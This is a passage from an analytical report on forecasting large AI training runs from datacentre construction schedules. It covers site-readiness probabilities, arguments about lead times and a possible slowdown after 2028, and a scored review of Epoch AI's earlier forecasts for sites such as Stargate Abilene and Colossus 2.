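A single date for each site hides how likely it is that some other site will be ready first. The full simulation deals with this by drawing a date and a size for every phase, but a coarse version for one run needs only a few lines of arithmetic. For 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP at one site, suppose that each site has the same illustrative chances:

- 30% that it opens on the listed date
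- 40% that it opens six months late
- 20% that it opens a year late
- 10% that it opens later still or never

Suppose also that each capacity estimate has an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.5 of the true value. Fairwater Wisconsin then has a 94% chance of being large enough, Hyperion's first stage 52%, and Cedar Rapids 25%. Multiplying the chance that a site is open by the chance that it is large enough gives the first five rows.

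| Site | 30 June 2028 | 31 December 2028 | 30 June 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar Rapids | 18% | 23% | 23% |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | 28% | 66% | 84% |
| Shackelford | 0% | 24% | 56% |
| Hyperion, first stage | 0% | 16% | 37% |
| Project Jupiter | 0% | 29% | 68% |
| At least one, if independent | 41% | 88% | 99% |
| At least one, if as closely linked as possible | 28% | 66% | 84% |

The median date is November 2028 in both of the last two rows, six months later than the site figures give directly. Having several backup sites does not make the median earlier, because most of them are due after Fairwater. They mainly reduce the chance of a very late date, and only if their problems are unrelated.

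Some problems would affect more than one site at once. If Rubin chips were 30% slower than Epoch AI assumes, Shackelford and the first stage of Hyperion would both be too small, while Fairwater and Project Jupiter would still be large enough. The true probabilities are therefore somewhere between the last two rows.

The Meta pair adds less to the chance of a very large run than its date suggests. There is a 30% chance that Cedar Rapids is fully open by the end of 2027, a 60% chance that Meta is its user, as in earlier examples, and about a 64% chance that the pair is large enough. Multiplying these gives an 11% chance that Meta could use the pair for such a run by then, rising to 27% by the middle of 2028. These figures don't account for the difficulty of training across two sites.

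### Do larger projects take longer?

These forecasts take the construction times of known projects as given. For sites that nobody has started building, a forecaster needs to know whether larger projects take longer. Epoch AI has argued, using figures from mid-2025, that every tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to lead time, the time from planning a model to releasing it. Its estimates depend on what the developer has to obtain at each scale.

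| Main constraint | Compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 years |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 years |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

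The second part of the argument is that nobody knows what returns a thousandfold increase in compute would bring, so investors prefer to pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, see how much the resulting models earn, and then decide on the next step. Longer lead times lengthen the wait at each step. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but the accumulated waits would delay this to around 2035.

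Epoch AI lists several objections to its own argument. xAI built the first part of Colossus 1 in 122 days. Developers can apply for permits before they have the money, and on a very large campus may be able to work on several buildings at once. Better ways of predicting a model's economic value would also let investors commit before seeing the returns. The size of the effect is also uncertain, since the essay's main estimate is a year for each tenfold increase, but it ends by comparing a possible four months with eight.

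Evidence from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI's planned compute spending roughly tripled in one year, faster than the 2.2-fold trend that was expected to slow. But the largest sites seem to take longer. The essay gave a date of late 2029 or 2030 for Hyperion, a lead time of four to five years. Epoch AI's forecast for the site was earlier for a time but has returned to the end of 2029.

The argument applies to a developer's whole stock of compute, so a training run can keep growing for another year or two if the developer gives it a larger share of the chips. The argument also doesn't push back the date of a site already under construction, because the site's schedule includes its lead time. But most of the sites for a run of 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP are still to come. The single-site trend reaches that size in October 2028, and adding a year for the tenfold increase from Colossus 2 would move the date to October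 2029.

### The case for a slowdown after 2028

A different argument starts from money. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, divides past growth into two parts in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025):

1. The largest training systems grew about 160-fold in speed between GPT-4's in 2022 and the one planned for Abilene in 2026, or 3.55-fold a year.
2. Chips became about 1.4 times as cost-effective each year. The rest of the growth came from spending, which rose about 2.35-fold a year between the systems of 2024 and 2026.
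3. If spending kept rising at that rate, a training system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considers the first borderline plausible and the second impossible unless AI has become a transformative commercial success.
4. Once spending stops rising, only the 1.4-fold improvement in chips remains.

Training systems would grow 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take about 22 years. Nesov also expects text data to run short. He estimates that one efficient design for a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need 1,400 trillion tokens. The chips would exist either way, but the shortage could affect whether a developer would want such a run.

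Several readers replied that the slowdown would be milder. One multiplied the improvement in chips by the growth in chip production and got growth of about 1.56-fold per year after the slowdown. Another pointed out that Nvidia's profit margins would shrink if demand stopped growing, which would make chips cheaper. Nesov answered that even the largest possible saving, about 60% of the cost of a system, would happen only once and would cut less than three years from the 22. But he accepted that spending might still rise by around 10% a year, which gives growth of 1.55-fold per year and moves the second 2,000-fold increase from 2050 to 2045.

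Others who replied suggested that the slowdown could be worse. Chip factories may run short of capacity around 2028 even if funding is available. Chip design also depends on research budgets, so if spending on chips stops growing, the 1.4-fold improvement may shrink too. Nesov replied that the 2022–2030 boom's effects on chip technology had yet to appear and might support progress into the 2030s.

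Spending had not stalled by late 2026, so the central prediction remains untested. The site plans, however, fall below Nesov's trend. Epoch AI estimates that Fairwater Wisconsin, the largest campus planned for the first half of 2028, will cost $86 billion, about three fifths of the trend's $140 billion. Nesov had already guessed in the comments that 2 GW sites were more likely than 5 GW sites in 2028, with 5 GW sites following in 2029–2031. Fairwater's 2.26 GW of IT power fits that guess well.

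### Which uncertainty dominates at one, two and four years

For a run about a year away, the feasible date depends mainly on how many chips the developer commits to it. Suppose OpenAI has 6 million H100e at the end of 2026 and its stock keeps growing about 3.4-fold a year. If it can combine sites and gives one run 20% of its chips, a run of 1 × 10²⁸ FLOP becomes feasible in February 2027. With 40%, the run was already feasible in July 2026, and with 10%, it becomes feasible in September 2027. This fourteen-month range is wider than the effect of any likely construction delay, because most of the buildings are already running or close to it.

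In a two-year forecast, start dates matter most if a run must fit on one campus. For a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, building Fairwater in 33 months instead of 24 would cause a nine-month delay, which backup sites would reduce to about six. Whether two sites can work together changes the date by another six months. Errors in site size matter mainly for sites close to the threshold of 2.79 million H100e, such as Hyperion. A forecaster with limited time would therefore learn more from checking the turbines at Hyperion and the foundations in Wisconsin than from refining estimates for sites far above or below that threshold.

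At four years, the growth rate matters more than everything else. The next table starts from Hyperion's planned 5.24 million H100e at the end of 2029 and shows when the largest site would reach the 13.9 million needed for 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

| Growth of the largest site after 2029 | Run fits on one site | Extra delay from a 30% shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold a year, the past trend | October 2030 | 3.6 months |
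| 2.3-fold, the low end of Epoch AI's simulations | March 2031 | 5 months |
| 1.55-fold, after the replies to Nesov | March 2032 | 10 months |
| 1.4-fold, Nesov's original figure | November 2032 | 13 months |

The dates differ by more than two years, while a six-month delay at every site would move each date by six months. The starting point may be too low, since a company could still begin a larger campus in 2027 and open it by the end of 2029. Epoch AI allows two to three years for a very large data centre, so a site for late 2030 would have to start between late 2027 and late 2028. Spending plans and power plant orders in those years will be better evidence about this run than progress on any building now on the list.

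## How accurate have site-based forecasts been so far?

Forecasts based on individual sites have so far been too early on dates but close on eventual size. In November 2025, Epoch AI named the months in which five American campuses would probably reach 1 GW of facility power. All five missed their dates, by a median of about four months, although the forecasts were made only two to eight months ahead.

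### Five forecasts from November 2025

Each forecast named only a month, so the table measures slips from the middle of that month. The 3.5-month slip mentioned earlier for Colossus 2 is measured from the end of February. Microsoft's Fayetteville site, now called Fairwater Atlanta, is on a 615-acre campus developed by QTS, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Microsoft’s newest AI ‘superfactory’ opens at sprawling Fayetteville campus* (2025).

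| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | Last evidence of less than 1 GW | Estimated date of 1 GW | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | 9 February 2026 | 23 March 2026 | 2.2 months |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 6 April 2026 | 15 June 2026 | 3.9 months |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 | Still below | None planned | – |
| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | 31 August 2026 | January–July 2027 (forecast) | 8–14 months |
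| Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | 10 September 2026 | 1 November 2026 (unconfirmed) | 3.6 months |

All five sites were still below 1 GW after their forecast months had ended, so they were late even if some of the estimated dates are wrong.

The date for Colossus 2 has the strongest evidence. SpaceX's stock-market filing describes the expansion, and Epoch AI found enough cooling for about 850 MW of IT power and enough turbines for about 900 MW. Either figure implies more than 1 GW of facility power. The evidence for the New Carlisle date is weaker, because Epoch AI inferred that date from how long earlier buildings had taken.

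Fairwater Atlanta was smaller than forecast. Epoch AI had called it "borderline 1 GW", but its later estimate of 636 MW of IT power implies only 760–890 MW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2–1.4. The shells of two more buildings were under construction in May 2026, but Epoch AI did not know whether Microsoft would be the tenant.

The date when Prometheus passes 1 GW of facility power depends on the assumed PUE. Epoch AI expects the campus to have 740 MW of IT power on 15 January 2027, which is just over 1 GW of facility power at a PUE of 1.4. At a PUE of 1.2, the campus wouldn't pass 1 GW until 14 July, when Epoch AI expects 868 MW of IT power. A forecaster who records the date without the PUE can't score this forecast properly.

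For a forecast of total compute, the relevant error is the capacity missing on a given date. The forecasts implied about 4 GW or more at the first four sites by the end of May 2026, but Epoch AI's later estimates give 2.6–2.7 GW, about a third less. By the end of July, the five sites had 4.2–4.4 GW instead of at least 5 GW, a shortfall of 12–16%. The gap narrowed because Colossus 2 and Fairwater Atlanta each added a large phase in mid-June.

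The dates may have been early partly because of how Epoch AI defines them. In its explanation of the 1 GW milestone, Epoch AI describes each date as the earliest point at which it expects a site to have reached the threshold. Such a date should be too early more often than too late, so a forecaster should not use it as a median. The dates were also based on how long similar buildings took, which should have allowed for ordinary delays, but in November 2025 that allowance was too small.

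### Stargate Abilene, revision by revision

Epoch AI has changed Abilene's schedule several times, and not always in the same direction.

| Version of the forecast | Buildings 3–4 | Buildings 5–6 | Buildings 7–8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 22 April 2026 | 1 April 2026 | Not known | July 2026 |
| 22 April 2026 | Late May 2026 | Not known | November 2026 |
| 4 September 2026 | 23 May 2026 | 1 November 2026 | 1 November 2026 |
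| 28 October 2026 | 23 May 2026 | 10 September 2026 | 1 November 2026 |

In an image from 15 January 2026, Building 3 seemed to have all its power and cooling equipment, and Epoch AI thought it was on track to open in three months. By 24 March, the completion date in a state filing for Building 4 had also passed. But an Oracle post on 22 April implied that only two buildings were running, and that day Epoch AI pushed back its forecast dates for Buildings 3 and 4 by about seven weeks. After reviewing Buildings 7 and 8, it also moved their forecast dates from July to November.

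The September version comes from Globaia (2026), which published a copy of Epoch AI's data as it stood on 4 September. In that copy, all four remaining buildings were due to open on 1 November. On 10 September, Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, so buildings 5 and 6 were at least seven weeks ahead of the forecast. Epoch AI added them to its data on 28 October, so its estimate for the site was about 255,000 H100e too low for almost seven weeks.

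The last step, from 618 to 824 MW of IT power, has no such confirmation. Epoch AI reasoned that Building 8 looked on 24 March roughly as Building 3 had in September, and that Building 3 then took seven months to open, in April. But Epoch AI has since moved Building 3's opening to 23 May, 239 days after the September image. The same interval from 24 March gives 18 November for Building 8. The published date of 1 November still depends on the April estimate, which Oracle's post had contradicted.

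### Projected dates that passed without an observation

On 1 November, Epoch AI's changelog listed Abilene's increase to 824 MW as "buildout progress". Epoch AI generates this log automatically from its data, so a projected opening probably appears as progress once its date arrives, whether or not anyone has checked the building. Older copies of the data support this explanation, since four of the five largest sites on the 30 November list include a step whose date exactly matches an earlier projection.

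| Site | Increase in H100e | Date of the step | Earlier copy with the same date | Latest dated evidence before the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Atlanta | 381,000 | 14 June 2026 | 11 June 2026 | Image from mid-May |
| New Carlisle | 132,000 | 19 October 2026 | 4 September 2026 | Image from 3 June |
| Stargate Abilene | 255,000 | 1 November 2026 | 11 June 2026 | Oracle's statement of 10 September |
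| Meta Prometheus | 234,000 | 30 November 2026 | 2 October 2026 | Drone images from 8 September |

Together these steps add 1.0 million H100e, or 21% of the capacity at the five largest sites. The share falls to 13% without Fairwater Atlanta, where drone images may have confirmed the step later. The same thing happened at smaller sites, such as Lake Mariner, which Anthropic uses. Its capacity rose from 42 to 210 MW on 31 October, the date already listed in June.

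These buildings may well be running. But comparing the earlier projection with the current list would show no slip, because both dates are the same guess. A capacity increase that does not match any earlier projection is more likely to be based on new evidence. One example is Colossus 2's rise to 1,246 MW in late November. Epoch AI had previously expected the next increase to come in February 2027 and reach 1,531 MW.

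In Globaia's September copy of Epoch AI's data, Prometheus grew by 223 MW between January and the start of August. Epoch AI had added that capacity by assuming three months of commissioning for the tents and a typical construction time for another building. After infrared video of the site was taken on 31 August, Epoch AI used it to revise the growth since January to 103 MW, less than half as much. The June data had even labelled the site's 760,000 H100e on 28 May as "observed".

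Three checks help to identify a passed date:

- Compare the date with older copies of the list.
- Look for an image, company statement or power reading from after that date.
- Read the note for phrases such as "estimate" or "rule of thumb".

Without later evidence, the forecaster should multiply the building's capacity by the probability that it is open, as for any other phase. For example, the roofs of New Carlisle's Buildings 17 and 18 were complete around 23 January 2026. With the median of 225 days and σ of 0.30 used earlier, the buildings have an 87% chance of being open by 5 December if they open at all, so they should add about 115,000 H100e to the average total instead of 132,000.

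Stargate UAE may be the next case. Its first 200 MW were due on 1 December 2026, but the latest image in the September copy was from November 2025.

### Were the largest sites cut or postponed?

Epoch AI's size forecasts have been more accurate. In November 2025 it expected Colossus 2 to have 1.4 million H100e in 2026, and the list of 30 November 2026 shows 1.475 million, 5% more. This result depended heavily on the date of the check, because until 27 November the list had 1.112 million, 21% less than the forecast, with no further growth expected that year.

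Epoch AI also forecast that Fairwater Wisconsin and Meta's Hyperion would each have about 5 million H100e when complete. Neither site is finished, so comparing these forecasts with the latest projections shows only how much the forecasts have changed.

| Version | Fairwater Wisconsin | Hyperion |
|---|---|---|
| 4 November 2025 | 5 million by September 2027 | 5 million, completion date unclear |
| 11 June 2026 | 0.89 million by February 2027 | 3.7 million by January 2028 |
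| 4 September 2026 | 4.53 million by May 2028 | 4.25 million by January 2028 |
| Latest page | 4.53 million by May 2028 | 5.24 million by the end of 2029 |

Epoch AI's June data left out the later buildings at Microsoft's Wisconsin campus, which is why the campus appears to shrink by more than 80% between the first two rows. Microsoft was redesigning that part of the site, and Epoch AI may not yet have estimated the new buildings' capacity. By July, Epoch AI had added them. The campus is now 9% smaller and eight months later than in the first forecast.

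The measured delay for the first building at Microsoft's Wisconsin site depends on which evidence of opening is used. Epoch AI forecast that it would open in March 2026. In mid-April, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote that the site was "going live ahead of schedule", which can only refer to Microsoft's own schedule. Epoch AI uses 16 April as the opening date, which makes the delay about one month. But The Energy Mag's *Microsoft's $3.3B Fairwater AI Data Center Goes Live Ahead of Schedule* (2026) noted that Microsoft had not clarified whether the site was running any workloads. Microsoft did not confirm that the building was operational until 23 June, according to Oladimeji's *Microsoft's First Data Center at Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin Campus Now Operational* (2026). By that date, the delay is just over three months.

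Hyperion's first phase is also running late. The November 2025 forecast gave an opening date of January 2028, but Epoch AI now expects it to open on 31 December 2028, almost a year later, because the site has to wait for its gas turbines.

Forecasts of the size of Hyperion's final phase are hard to score because Meta keeps enlarging the project. Its projected cost rose from $10 billion in December 2024 to more than $200 billion, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s $200 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana*. Epoch AI's forecast of 5 million H100e could therefore be accurate for the buildings it covered but far too low for the finished campus.

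### Are newer forecasts still too early?

Several dates in the June 2026 data still appear to have been too early. Epoch AI later moved the opening of Goodnight's first building from 15 June to 15 December 2026, Madison's next phase from September 2026 to March 2027, and Shackelford's first building from January to August 2027. Other dates moved earlier, Colossus 2's June expansion by about two weeks and Abilene's Buildings 5 and 6 by about seven. The new dates for the three delayed projects are also forecasts, so the final delays may be larger or smaller.

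Some newer forecasts already allow for delays. For Stargate Milam in Texas, past build times pointed to the start of 2028, but Epoch AI used 31 December 2028 in the September copy, explaining that delays are more likely than early openings and that there is still little data on build times. It made a similar allowance for Project Jupiter. Adding the four-month median slip from the November 2025 forecasts to these dates would count the same delays twice. That correction suits only forecasts made with a similar method to the ones that ran late.

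### Forecasts of the total and of the largest runs

The best-known 2025 forecast of total compute, made for *AI 2027*, did not rely on a list of sites. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress published in April 2025, predicted that the world's AI compute would grow from about 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. Growth at a constant percentage rate between those figures gives 19 million at the end of 2025 and about 42 million at the end of November 2026. Estimates from chip sales are 20 million sold by the end of 2025 and 30–39 million in operation by the end of November 2026. The forecast is therefore on track or slightly too high, even though many individual buildings opened late. Totals can be easier to predict than sites because chips meant for a late building can run elsewhere.

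The scenario's largest training run is further off track. Nesov calculated in 2025 that a 2027 run about 100 times the size of GPT-4.5's would need about 30,000 racks of Rubin chips by early 2027, using 5 GW and costing $150 billion. He considered this borderline implausible and thought 0.5–2 GW of Rubin chips was more likely. Even that estimate now looks too early, since Goodnight and the Abilene expansion, two of the largest campuses for which Epoch AI projects Rubin chips, should receive theirs in September and October 2027.

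Nesov also made a forecast for Stargate Abilene that can be compared with what Oracle and Crusoe built.

| Quantity | Nesov's forecast | Epoch AI's later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| First two buildings | Summer 2025 | September and December 2025 |
| Whole campus | Most of it in 2026 | 1 November 2026 (unconfirmed) |
| Racks of 72 chips | 6,000–7,000 | 5,600 |
| Cost | $25–30 billion | $31.2 billion |

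The hardware forecast was good. He expected the campus to support a training run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, or 1 × 10²⁸ in 8-bit. Under the two sets of assumptions used earlier (30% utilisation for 100 days and 35% for 120 days), the finished campus could do 2.6–3.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. The forecast was therefore 1.4 to 1.9 times too high, mostly because it implies higher utilisation or a longer run. It covered only what the chips could do, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI has used the whole campus for one run.

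In November 2025, Epoch AI wrote that if trends continued, the largest training run in two years could use around 2.5 million H100e. That forecast can't be checked until late 2027. No single site on the current list should have that many by then. Goodnight comes closest, with 2.28 million in the September copy, followed by Cedar Rapids, with 2.25 million after its October revision. But a developer that can combine sites could still reach 2.5 million. If OpenAI's chip stock grows as assumed earlier, a fifth of it in November 2027 would be about 3.4 million H100e.

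### How to keep score

A forecaster needs to save the whole forecast on the day it is made. For each phase, the saved copy should contain:

- the site's coordinates, the buildings included, and the planned owner and user
- the median opening date, its range, and the chance that the phase never opens
- IT power, peak PUE, chip type and H100e
- the latest evidence, its date, and whether the phase is observed, inferred or projected

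Coordinates are needed to match sites between lists because names change. "Microsoft Fayetteville" and "Fluidstack Lake Mariner" are now called Fairwater Atlanta and Anthropic Lake Mariner, so someone searching the current list for the old names might conclude that the projects had disappeared. Saved data also needs checking, because the June file includes a test entry that repeats Google Omaha's capacity and would count it twice in a total. The forecasts to score are the dated entries rather than Globaia's monthly figures, which spread each increase evenly between two dates. The monthly figures show 746,000 H100e at Abilene on 1 October, although the dated entries in the same file have no new buildings there until 1 November.

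The simplest way to score a forecast date is to subtract it from the actual date. The median of these differences measures bias, and the median of their absolute values measures the typical error. A site that has not opened yet should stay in the calculation, with a slip of at least the time since its forecast date. In the November forecasts, the three sites that reached 1 GW slipped by an average of 3.2 months, but that average leaves out the other two sites, which had the worst results. With all five included, the median slip is 3.9 months, and it will stay the same however late Prometheus is.

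The Brier score measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not), so lower scores are better. Suppose the question is whether each of the five sites would reach 1 GW by 30 June 2026. Treating the November dates as certain gives 100% for the first four sites and 0% for Abilene. Only New Carlisle and Colossus 2 reached 1 GW in time, so the score is (0 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 0) ÷ 5 = 0.40. Giving 70% to the first four and 10% to Abilene would have scored 0.23, slightly better than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time. Epoch AI described its dates as "likely", not certain, so the 0.40 applies only to a user who treated them as certain.

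The ratio of actual to forecast capacity is a better score for size forecasts than the difference, because it treats large and small sites alike. Power and H100e need separate scores so that an error about the chip type is not mistaken for an error about the building. Scoring capacity on a fixed date is also useful, because a campus that reaches its full size two years late leaves the total below forecast for those two years.

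The sample should include every project in the saved forecast, even if a later list drops it. Predictions about which company will use each site should be scored separately. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that OpenAI pulled out of the Abilene expansion after construction had begun. A forecast that assigned those buildings to OpenAI was wrong about the user, although Microsoft's buildings are still going ahead.

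Epoch AI's list has a different bias because it includes a planned site only after construction starts. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) mentions "phantom data centers" that have sought power without firm construction plans. Epoch AI's record cannot be used to measure how often such projects fail.

### What five forecasts can show

If each site were equally likely to be early or late against its forecast, and the five were independent, all five would be late only 1 time in 32. The five delays are therefore fairly good evidence that the November 2025 dates were too early. The evidence is weaker than these odds suggest, because Epoch AI made all five forecasts with similar methods and the sites may have faced the same shortages.

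All five forecasts in the sample were late, but this gives only a rough idea of how often such forecasts are late. Even if the five were independent, the true rate could be as low as 55% at 95% confidence. The typical delay is also uncertain, because the shortest was about two months and one campus may never reach 1 GW. None of the forecasts extended more than about eight months ahead, so they provide no direct evidence about two-year forecasts.

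The dates of several more forecasts are approaching. Epoch AI expects the first building at Goodnight on 15 December 2026, another at Prometheus on 15 January 2027, the second at Fairwater Wisconsin on 20 February and the third at Colossus 2 on 25 February. Scoring each forecast will require an image, a power reading or a clear company statement from after its date.
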